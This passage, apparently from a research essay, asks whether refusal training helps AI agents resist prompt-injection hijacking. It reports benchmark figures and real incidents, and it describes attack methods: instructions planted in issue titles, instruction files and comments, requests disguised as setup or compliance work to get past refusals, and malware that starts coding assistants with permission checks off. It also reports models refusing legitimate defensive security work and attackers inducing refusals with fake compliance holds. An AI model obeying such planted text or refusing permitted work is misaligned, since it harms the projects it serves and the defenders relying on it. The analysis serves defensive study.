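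Each attack could run only on jobs with a suitable place to hide the planted text, which gave 26,220 runs without any added defence. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of each run and labelled it as hijacked, not hijacked or refused. An agent that only noticed or quoted the planted text did not count as hijacked. Separate programs checked for effects of the attack, such as a stolen file or an altered password. The table gives results for some of the models and the mean for all 19.

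| Model | Hijacked, by the judge | Hijacked, by physical evidence | Refused | Finished the user's job under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 0.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 0.1% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 1.0% | 42.5% |
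| Mean of all 19 | 19.6% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 51.3% |

No model refused more than 1.0% of the time. On average, the agent neither refused nor was hijacked in about 80% of the runs, so most of the unsuccessful attacks failed for reasons other than an explicit refusal.

A spending limit cut many of Sonnet 4.6's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading its 3.2% hijack rate as resistance. The physical evidence suggests a rate of 11.4%. When people reviewed a sample of runs, the judge agreed with them only moderately and tended to miss hijacks, so the true rates could be higher.

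GPT-5 was both competent and easy to hijack. It finished the user's work 94.3% of the time, but it often mistook planted instructions for a necessary part of the job and carried them out too. A model that treats a planted instruction as a setup step has no reason to refuse it unless the step itself looks wrong.

### Why attacks fail without a refusal

The simplest reason is that the agent never reads the attacker's text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured how often this happens in a small study of 20 office scenarios, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each job normally took three tools, and the planted instruction appeared in the output of the first, second or third.

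| Where the instruction appeared | Agents that read it | Readers that obeyed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 60% |
| Second tool | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Third tool | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 10% |

The overall rate is the chance that the agent reads the attacker's instruction multiplied by the chance that it obeys after reading it. For the second tool, this is 0.35 × 0.57, or 20%. Refusal training can affect only the chance of obeying. Most of the drop between the first and second tools came from agents that finished before reaching the attacker's text.

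Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted instructions in the same scenarios. But when the instruction was in the first tool's output, Haiku answered nine of the 20 requests without using any tool. In those nine cases it never saw the instruction, but it also wasn't much use as a mail assistant because it hadn't read the mail. In the other 11, it seems to have read the instruction and not acted on it.

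Rashidi divides such cases into two kinds. In principled rejection, the agent recognises that the instruction is illegitimate and declines it. In incidental bypass, the agent ignores the instruction because it is irrelevant to the user's task. For example, an assistant looking up today's meetings might ignore an order to forward data to a stranger only because forwarding data doesn't help it list meetings.

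He can't separate the two using his data, because he inferred what happened mainly from the number of steps the agent took. Even his example of principled rejection is unclear. Haiku ran a security audit whose output contained an instruction to expand someone's permissions. Haiku then reported that the audit was complete and that no immediate action was needed, without mentioning the instruction. It may have recognised an attack and silently declined, or ignored the instruction as irrelevant.

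This makes the low refusal rates in INFUSE harder to interpret. A model might silently leave out a harmful step because its training taught it to do so, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that refusal training was useless. A refusal also isn't always evidence that the training worked. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish agents that recognised an attack from agents that stopped because they lacked some ability, their environment failed, or the planted text described an obstacle that didn't exist.

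Incidental bypass is poor protection against a careful attacker, who can plant a request that fits the agent's task. In one of Rashidi's scenarios, the user asked for a summary of a financial report, and a planted instruction to submit the data to a fake regulator succeeded from two different positions. In another, the user asked for a thank-you email to the team, and a planted instruction to secretly copy in a stranger never succeeded. With only 20 scenarios, this evidence is only suggestive, but GPT-5's behaviour in INFUSE is consistent with this pattern. The credential thief could present her request as a routine part of code review, and the reviewer would then have to recognise that she has no right to make it.

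### Checking for harm and checking for strangers' instructions

Nguyen and colleagues also tested five defences on five models. They used 20 of their attacks on up to ten jobs where agents were especially vulnerable, so the success rate without a defence was 58.2% instead of 19.6%. Two of the defences, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, are classifiers that developers use to detect unsafe content in chats. The other three changed what the agent read. Instructional hardening told it not to follow planted instructions, delimiters labelled each piece of outside material by type, and input transformation paraphrased the material.

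| Defence | Mean attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing outside material | 41.9% |
| Marking outside material | 25.7% |
| Telling the agent not to follow planted instructions | 14.3% |

The chat classifiers and refusal training both look for harmful content, though the classifiers do so outside the model. They failed to stop most of the attacks that had been succeeding. The two defences that highlighted where text came from did much better. These results suggest that detecting harm is a weak way to stop hijacking that doesn't involve stealing data, at least with these classifiers and this way of presenting the agent's activity to them. None of the 20 attacks involved stealing data, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers would protect the code reviewer's key.

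They are weaker evidence about refusal training itself. A model has more information about its own task than a chat classifier that is given a piece of command output, so it may be better at recognising a harmful step. The comparison also isn't exact, because four of the five models were tested with the last three defences in the table on only seven jobs. Finally, the attacks were the same throughout, and an attacker who knew about the warning could rewrite her text to get around it.

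When the agents were under attack, the warning raised the share of ordinary jobs that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's share by 16.9 points. A deployer would need to test the warning on its own agent before relying on it.

### Testing the same agents for misuse and hijacking

Some benchmarks cover both threats. OS-Harm, which Kuntz and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests agents that operate a computer's desktop. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), it includes deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and harm that nobody intended. RiOSWorld, a similar benchmark, sorts risks by whether they come from the user's instructions or the computer environment. Because such benchmarks test the same agent with the same tools against both threats, they can show whether an agent that refuses a malicious user also resists hijacking by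 an outside attacker.

In OS-BLIND, a successor described in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), every instruction from the user is innocent, and the danger comes from the task's surroundings or from how the agent carries it out. For example, a user might ask an agent to forward a document without realising that it contains a password. The researchers adapted some openly malicious tasks into innocent-looking ones with the same setting. This is useful for studying refusals, because it changes how harmful the request sounds while keeping the task similar.

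An agent may also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests for this, and its attacks succeeded 73.63% of the time against Claude Code running the Qwen3-Coder model. *AgentHazard* concludes that a model's safety training doesn't reliably carry over when the model works as an agent. If so, a high refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how a model will behave as an agent when its own user is malicious, and probably a worse guide to how it will treat planted instructions.

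System cards, the safety reports companies publish with their models, now often include separate results for misuse and injection. The security company NeuralTrust has collected Anthropic's figures on how often its models refused malicious computer-use tasks. Three of these models were also tested in the Arena.

| Model | Refused malicious computer-use tasks | Hijacked in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
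| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.39% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.08% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.68% | 1.3% |

The models that refused more were hijacked less. But with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The more capable models also did better on both measures, so capability could explain the pattern. The sizes of the differences don't match either. Opus and Sonnet refused at nearly the same rate, yet attackers succeeded twice as often against Sonnet as against Opus.

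The link between refusal rates and resistance to hijacking looks weaker in later Claude models. Opus 4.6 refused 88.34% of the malicious computer-use tasks, nearly the same as Opus 4.5. It resisted 200 hijacking attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports, attackers had a 78.6% chance of at least one success by the 200th try. Opus 4.8 also varied by setting. A single attempt succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding, according to VentureBeat, and about 31% of the time in a browser. The model's training was the same in both settings, so one refusal rate can't predict how easily it can be hijacked in each.

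Refusal rates vary with the setting too. *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle* reports that Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious requests in one coding test but did worse in Claude Code.

Mythos 5 ranked differently on the two kinds of test. Anthropic reports that it scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on tests of coding and computer-use safety. But it had the best result of any model up to then on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the Arena.

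Anthropic says Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and is notably better at resisting prompt injections. It also refuses legitimate cyber-related requests more often. Much else can change between two generations of a model, so this comparison doesn't show whether the extra refusals contributed to the better resistance.

OpenAI's latest flagship also improved at resisting both jailbreaks and injections. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 1,810 injection attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of resistance to indirect injections, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

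These gains could easily have separate causes. OpenAI trained Astra directly on injection attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that also wrote some of the prompts in the jailbreak tests. The company changed other parts of the training too, including the mix of text at the start and the way it graded the model's behaviour later. The jailbreak tests also ran without the released product's safeguards, while the 8.5% comes from a version with safeguards on.

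Comparing models across system cards is even riskier. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of 20.0% within 15 attempts for Sol on a Gray Swan benchmark, while OpenAI gives 27.0%. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared with the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5. In Anthropic's own comparison, Mythos 5 came second at 2.6%, and Sonnet 5 had 5.9%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 4.8 had 5.5% on the same test, so Anthropic had improved quickly. Attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios.

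Another OpenAI test exposed agents to a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as disclosing private information or approving access for others. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's figure doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Agents can also misuse their authority when nobody is attacking them. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, Sol caused some unintended harm in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. A written policy on when to ask the user for approval cut Sol's rate to 8.0% but Astra's only to 3.0%. An agent that learns to check what its user has authorised may avoid these mistakes and some hijacks, with no change in how it answers requests for malware.

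### An experiment that would isolate refusal training

In some of these comparisons, models that refuse misuse more often tend to be hijacked less, but the pattern is uneven, and training against misuse and hijacking usually improves at the same time. Measuring how much refusal training contributes to resisting hijacking would require changing only that training.

Comparing a finished model with its base version, from before the developer trained it to follow instructions, wouldn't work well as a shortcut because base models already refuse some requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base models on 200 harmful requests, and the Qwen model refused 97.5%, the Llama model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. Later training also makes a model better at following instructions and using tools, which could make it easier to hijack for reasons unrelated to refusals.

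A better test would start with one model that can already use tools and make four copies. One copy would get refusal training, another would get training to ignore planted instructions, a third would get both, and the last would get the same amount of training on neutral material. Each copy would do the same jobs in the same software, under the same attacks. If refusal training helps by itself, attackers should succeed less often against the first copy than against the neutral one. Comparing the third copy with the second would show whether refusal training adds anything once a model resists planted instructions well, which is more useful for developers to know.

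The planted instructions should come in pairs. One would request something that looks harmful whoever asks, such as a ransom demand, and the other something that is wrong only because a stranger asks, such as forwarding the sales figures. If premise 4 holds only for openly harmful hijacks, refusal training should lower attackers' success on the first kind and make little difference on the second. The experiment should also include attackers who revise their text for each copy. It should record whether the agent read the instruction and how it reasoned about it, because otherwise an agent that never reached the planted text would count as a success for its training.

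An 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 900 independent attempts on each copy. Repeated attempts at the same job are not fully independent, so in practice the test would need more. INFUSE ran more than 1,500 attacks on most of its models, so a sample of this size is feasible. Rashidi's 20 trials per condition were far too few. In one of his comparisons, success fell from 60% to 25% when the planted instruction was reworded, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

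A version needing fewer resources would compare an open-weight model with an abliterated copy. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that suppressing a single pattern of internal activity switches off most refusals. If the altered copy were no easier to hijack, the model's resistance would have to come mostly from something other than that pattern. If it were easier to hijack, the result would be less clear, because the change might also have damaged other abilities, and switching off refusals doesn't undo everything the model learned from refusal training.

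None of these evaluations made either comparison. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that varied training against unauthorised instructions rather than refusal training. Training to rank instructions by source also made Wallace and colleagues' model more resistant to jailbreaks, while Meta-SecAlign training made an email assistant send more unauthorised replies. Both experiments compared a trained model with its original, and the same method could measure how refusal training affects resistance to hijacking.

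## Attacks on working deployments

Between August 2025 and March 2026, attackers tried to hijack AI agents that real projects relied on. Records of these attacks can't isolate the effect of refusal training, but they can help show whether the model's decision to obey or decline determined the outcome. It did if the agent declined when obeying would have caused damage, or obeyed when declining would have prevented the damage.

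A handful of cases can show that an attack worked or failed in a particular way, but not how often that happens. Most of the accounts come from security companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. The accounts also leave out attacks that failed because an agent silently ignored a hidden instruction, since nobody had anything to report. Most of the attacks described here took place on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and outsiders can check some of the companies' claims against its public logs.

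### The hackerbot-claw campaign

On 20 February 2026, someone opened a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Between 27 February and 2 March, the account proposed 16 code changes, opened two issues (bug reports or requests) and posted eight comments across nine repositories. These counts come from *When an AI agent came knocking*, in which Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe the attacks on their employer, the monitoring company Datadog.

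Most of the attacks exploited ordinary automation. Many projects have scripts that run whenever an outsider proposes a change, for example to check its formatting. Some of these scripts run the outsider's code, or paste text the outsider controls into a command, with access to a token that permits changes to the project. An attacker can exploit such a script without manipulating a model.

The bot first targeted a Microsoft project, hiding a command in the name it gave its copy of the code. In *hackerbot-claw*, an account by the security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) infers from a long pause in the logs that the command probably ran. In *Hackerbot-Claw*, Cohen (2026) treats this as unconfirmed.

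At Datadog, the bot hid a command in a file name. The first attempt failed, but a second one worked 18 minutes later, and the bot added a harmless change to a side copy of the code. Rules covering the whole organisation kept it out of the main copy. Datadog's AI detector flagged the first attempt about half a minute after it arrived, but the script had already tried to run the command.

About two hours later, the bot tried to hijack Claude, which was sorting new issues and assigning them to teams in another Datadog repository. The bot opened one issue telling Claude to label every open issue, and another telling it to edit the file that lists who owns each part of the code. Claude identified both as attacks and went on sorting.

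The worst attack came early the next morning and hit Trivy, a widely used program that checks software for known security flaws. One of Trivy's scripts ran the bot's code and exposed a powerful token, although, as Cohen points out, the script contained a comment that it never ran code from proposed changes. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used the token to write directly to the project. They then made the repository private, deleted years of releases, and published a malicious extension for code editors under the company's name.

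Ninety minutes later, the bot reached a project called ambient-code/platform, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed proposed changes. Claude started each review by reading the project's instruction file, and the bot's proposed change replaced that file with instructions to edit the project's front page, save the edit to the repository, and post a comment approving the bot's work. Claude opened its review with a warning about prompt injection and followed none of the instructions. Twelve minutes later, the bot tried again with instructions that resembled an ordinary review policy, and Claude again declined to follow them. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

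The bot then went back to ordinary automation. That evening it stole a token from awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go, and ran a command in the Akri project. On 2 March, an encoding error stopped its command at RustPython before it could do anything useful. Sharma counts four, five or six successful attacks in different parts of the same post, probably because some are inferred from timing.

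### How much Claude's refusals mattered

Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held. This overlooks Datadog, where the organisation's rules limited the damage from an attack that no model had a chance to refuse. Hamsen and colleagues also say that even if Claude had obeyed the instructions in the two issues, the attacker couldn't have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository.

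At ambient-code, the reviewer had tools for reading proposed changes and commenting on them, but none for writing files or saving changes. Claude couldn't have altered the front page even if it had obeyed the attacker, so its decision affected only the smaller part of the attack, the false approval. If Claude had posted that approval, a maintainer who trusted it might have accepted the poisoned instruction file, which later Claude sessions would then have loaded.

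Judging by the log of its reasoning, Claude recognised the second attempt from the change it had been asked to review. The software had presented the attacker's file as trusted instructions, but the change showed that an outsider had just rewritten that file, so Claude could work out where the instructions came from. An agent doing some other job might not have had this clue.

Both sets of attacks were also conspicuous. The first file at ambient-code contained instructions to announce a successful prompt injection on the front page, and the Datadog issues included instructions for Claude to ignore all its previous instructions. Hamsen and colleagues don't treat their agent's success as proof of safety, citing Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of hijacking Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance of hijacking Sonnet 4.5. At Datadog and at ambient-code, Claude faced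 only two attempts.

The campaign's operator both chose a model to use and tried to hijack one that someone else had deployed. If the profile was truthful, Claude was both the chosen model and a target. In that case, Anthropic's training kept Claude from being hijacked at ambient-code but not from helping the attacker. Claude may have refused few of the operator's requests, since the profile presented the work as security research, much as GTG-1002 had claimed to work for a security firm. The operator could also have responded to a refusal by switching to another model, whereas the refusals at ambient-code ended the attack there.

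The profile's claims are hard to verify. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* says the attacker used OpenClaw, an AI agent. Cohen thinks a person chose the targets and made the main decisions while a language model wrote and delivered the attacks. Under either description, the operator was free to choose the model.

### The stolen publishing token at Cline

A few weeks earlier, another Claude agent had probably let an attacker in. In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, set up Claude Opus 4.5 to respond to new GitHub issues, which anyone with an account could open. The agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web.

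According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the maintainers had restricted Claude's access to the repository so that it could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. However, Claude's workspace shared a store of reusable files with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who could run a program in Claude's workspace could plant files in that store for the publishing job to pick up. The attacker could then steal that job's tokens, so Claude's delegated authority was in effect much larger than its listed permissions.

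In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how he found this flaw and tested it on his own copy of the project. He wrote an issue title that reported a tool error and told Claude to install a helper program before continuing. Claude installed it in every attempt, and the helper ran his code immediately, before Claude had a chance to inspect it. The model had done well in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena but still followed a request that resembled routine setup.

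Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful response, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of the program that also installed OpenClaw. It stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to Likhith (2026). Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that the rest of the release was unchanged; another attacker could have done more harm.

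The evidence that the attacker got in through Claude is strong but circumstantial. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the attack using public archives and an AI research tool, and found an issue from 28 January whose title copied one from Khan's test project, which had been public. A few days later, Cline's nightly jobs began failing in a way that Khan associates with tampering. Khan still considers it unclear how the attacker got in, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

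If Bargury is right, a refusal would have stopped that attempt, but perhaps not the attacker. He opened and closed more test issues over the next three days and could have practised on a private copy, as Khan did. Claude's decision was probably necessary for the theft, but Cline could still have prevented the release afterwards by acting on Khan's report or deleting the right token on 9 February. Because it did neither, the attacker had time to use what he had stolen.

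### Why the agents may have behaved differently

All three projects used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's tool for running Claude inside a project's automation, but they configured it differently.

| | ambient-code reviewer | Datadog issue sorter | Cline issue responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, version not given | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Where the planted text was | The project's instruction file | The body of an issue | The title of an issue |
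| What it asked for | Alter a page and post a false approval | Label every issue or edit the list of code owners | Install a helper program |
| What the agent could reach | Comments on proposed changes | No sensitive secrets or code changes, according to Datadog | Any command in its workspace, and indirectly the publishing tokens |
| Result | Declined twice | Declined twice | Obeyed in all of Khan's tests and probably in the real attack |

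The agent's permissions explain why the attack on Cline did so much harm, but not why the agent obeyed. The standing instructions may have helped at Datadog, where they included defences that the attacker explicitly told Claude to ignore. Standing instructions can't explain the refusals at ambient-code, because the software there told Claude to read the attacker's file as the project's master instructions.

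Sonnet 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, which could account for some of the difference, but the requests seem at least as important. Labelling every issue in a project, or approving a change on its author's orders, has little to do with the job the agent was given, while installing a missing tool could easily be part of it. GPT-5 made a similar mistake in the INFUSE tests when it treated planted instructions as setup steps. Giving Sonnet 4.6 the Cline issue title in the same workspace would help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the request.

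### A request for a key that didn't look like one

Microsoft published research in June 2026 on an attack very similar to the credential thief's. Its researchers built a test project around Claude Code Action, let outsiders trigger the agent, and tried to extract the key the agent used to call Anthropic's service. Anthropic had already kept such keys away from commands the agent ran, but the tool for reading files didn't have the same protection.

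Microsoft's researchers expected Claude to refuse to print a recognisable key, so they presented the task as a compliance review and asked for the key in a slightly altered form. Claude read the key and wrote it out in that form. The alteration also got the key past GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials, and an attacker could easily have restored the original.

Here the outcome did depend on the model's decision, because the key would have stayed private if Claude had refused. Refusal training may have forced the researchers to disguise their request, but Claude complied with the disguised version. Microsoft doesn't give a success rate, so a company can't tell from this test how often a similar disguise would work. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it. The file-reading tool can no longer open the files that exposed the key, which blocks that route whether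 or not Claude recognises the attack.

Microsoft also found an attacker using a harmless-looking request outside the laboratory. The attacker asked an AI bot in a copy of a large documentation project for what appeared to be a feature that would collect diagnostic data. The bot found the right page, added hidden code, and proposed the change. If a maintainer had accepted it, the page would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to rehearse. The attack would have worked on the real project only if a person or another automated process had accepted the change.

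### Malware that starts the victim's own assistant

Some attackers already have a program running on the victim's computer and use it to start the victim's AI coding assistant. The program passes its request to the assistant as though the user had typed it, so training the model to distrust outside text doesn't help. The assistant can decline only if the request looks harmful, so these attacks test ordinary refusal training more directly than most attacks do.

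However, the attacker differs from a typical hijacker. His program already has the user's permissions, so he mainly wants the assistant's skill at finding valuable files. Any assistant on the computer will do. If one refuses, he can try the next, and if they all refuse, he can still steal whatever his own code can find.

In August 2025, an attacker did this through Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* reports that the attacker stole a publishing token through a flaw in an automated script, again without needing a model, and then released altered versions of Nx. These versions collected login tokens from each victim's computer and asked Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q to list other files that might be worth stealing.

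*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, gives the best available figures on how the assistants responded. In leaked data from over a thousand cases, Wiz found that about half of the victims had at least one of the assistants installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often.

GitGuardian (2025) found that the malware targeted an assistant on 366 computers but obtained the requested list of files on only 95. GitGuardian suggests that many of the other assistants refused. But Wiz found assistants that had run out of credit, lacked a valid login, or could only search the current folder, so the 271 failures shouldn't all count as refusals.

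The refusals made little difference to the total damage. The attack exposed more than 2,000 valid secrets, while Wiz found fewer than 100 in the files that the assistants had helped locate. Even if every assistant had refused, the malware's ordinary code would still have taken the login tokens. The attacker later used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

The attacker also reworded the request. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, identified four versions, all released within about two hours, and ran them on a test computer. In the first, the attacker openly asked for files connected with cryptocurrency wallets and passwords. Claude refused every time, while Gemini always complied and listed 37,810 files in one run. The attacker presented the second version as coming from an authorised security tester, and Claude listed 181,071 files.

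The last two versions asked Claude to search for configuration files and didn't mention wallets or security testing. Claude produced a useful list in only two of ten further tries at the third version, but McCarty attributes the poor results to limits on which folders it could search. With the fourth version, it found 89 files. The softer wording avoided the refusal but made the search less precise.

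Wiz says that the version of the prompt that mentioned security testing led to refusals on victims' computers, whereas Claude complied when McCarty tried it. McCarty reports only one Claude run with that wording, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to differences between the computers. Both accounts suggest that whether an assistant refused depended heavily on how the attacker described the search.

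The extension that the attacker published after breaking into Trivy used the same method. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, confirms that version 1.8.12 contained code for using local AI assistants to steal information, and GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) also lists version 1.8.13. According to Cohen, the extension tried to start five assistants, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, with their permission checks turned off. Version 1.8.12 presented the theft as a forensic investigation and claimed that the law required the assistant to send out what it found. Version 1.8.13 asked the assistant to write a report on the user's tools and login tokens and publish it in a new repository under the user's account.

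Cohen argues that assistants running in this mode carry out the task without judging whether a claim of authority is legitimate. The Nx attack is evidence that this isn't always true, because that malware also turned off permission checks and Claude still refused almost a quarter of the time. Turning off these checks stops the wrapper from asking the user to approve each action, but it doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model.

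It isn't known whether any assistant followed the Trivy extension's instructions. Cohen found no public repositories with the name specified in the later version, and suggests that either nobody installed that version or the data left by another route. The repositories would also be missing if the assistants had refused.

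## How refusals can harm the people who rely on the model

A model that refuses malware writers will also refuse some of the people who defend against them, because both groups ask about the same things. Malware writers can switch to another model, and defenders often could too, but a defender's employer may have approved only one model or may have no other ready when it's needed.

Hugging Face had to switch models in July 2026 while investigating a break-in by an AI agent. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with hosted frontier models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the credentials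 mentioned in the log from reaching an outside provider.

Hugging Face points out that no usage policy restrained its attacker. OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the intrusion during a cyber evaluation, but a criminal with an altered open-weight model would have had the same advantage. Hugging Face doesn't regard the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

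### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided the useful details as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent work, at 43.8% for securing a system's settings and 34.3% for analysing malware. No model refused to help read logs.

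Students who said they had permission were refused more often. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. That would be reasonable, since GTG-1002 told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Attackers can easily make the same claim as defenders, so a model that always believed it would help both.

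These models date from 2024, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. But the problem persists. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block some harmless security requests, with a larger safety margin than on earlier models. The older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. SecurityWeek reports that at least 95% of early sessions never triggered this switch, but that figure covers all users, and a security team could trigger it far more often. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to explain a worm that targets Claude Code, and a safeguard blocked the request.

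Some of these blocks do not hinder attackers. After someone reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The malware writer can use Kimi for such work, while a defender who stays with Fable 5 loses its help. The wide margin is easier to justify for tasks that only Fable 5 can do, because a classifier that blocks more borderline requests also misses fewer dangerous ones.

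AI companies now offer to verify defenders' identities before the conversation starts. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and soon added more tiers, the highest of which give access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers for its newest models. Much of this loosening applies to filters, which a company can relax for one customer, but OpenAI had to make a separate model to loosen the trained refusals as well.

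An identity check is much harder to fake than a claim made in a chat, but it may come too late. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, complained that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. That seems too strong, because OpenAI already had such a scheme. But a scheme that takes time to join is of little use to a company that discovers an intrusion before applying.

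### When the attacker wants a refusal

A hijacker usually wants the agent to do something, but she may gain just as much if it refuses. Suppose someone submits a fix for a serious flaw in the software company's product, and the credential thief wants the flaw to stay open. She posts a comment on the fix with an invented legal notice that forbids anyone to approve it. The code reviewer takes the notice as a reason to stop and leaves the fix unreviewed, which looks like caution to anyone who checks the log.

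In an induced refusal, an attacker plants a false warning or alarming text to stop a model from doing legitimate work. A thief who does this to delay a company's fix is still a hijacker, because only a refusal by the company's own model would delay it. Training the model to refuse won't protect the company, because stopping looks harmless, and such training may even help the thief.

Researchers first studied this in systems that look up documents before answering a question. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted "blocker" document could stop such a system from answering a particular question, even though most of the documents it retrieved were genuine. Part of the blocker repeated the question so that the system would retrieve it, and the rest pushed the model to say that it lacked information or that answering would be unsafe. A business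 owner could use this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. Users can fact-check a false answer but not a refusal, and models refuse often enough that another refusal looks normal.

Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to block. This is some evidence that refusal training creates the weakness, but it is only a correlation among models that are now old. An attacker may not need the model to refuse openly. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes planted text containing a made-up privacy rule or data embargo, which leads the model to politely explain the procedure instead of answering the question.

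### Fifty-one tasks with a false warning

When an agent refuses, it can leave more undone than a chatbot can. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, November 2026) tested induced refusal on agents that publish documents, send messages and change records. The tasks came from AgentAbstain, a benchmark that pairs jobs an agent should do with similar jobs it should decline. Xiao started with 63 pairs and kept the 51 in which the agent could read planted text.

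Each attack added a fake compliance hold to something the agent would read, such as a file or a note, and left the official records unchanged. The notice was labeled as unverified and from an unknown outside sender. A real attacker would be unlikely to include such a label, so in this respect the test was easy for the agents.

Xiao ran the tasks with the benchmark's ordinary instructions and again with an added instruction to put caution first. Xiao counted an induced refusal when the agent completed a task under the ordinary instructions but failed the same task with the added one.

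| Model | Induced refusals, ordinary instructions | Induced refusals, caution first | Clean tasks completed, ordinary instructions | Clean tasks completed, caution first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |

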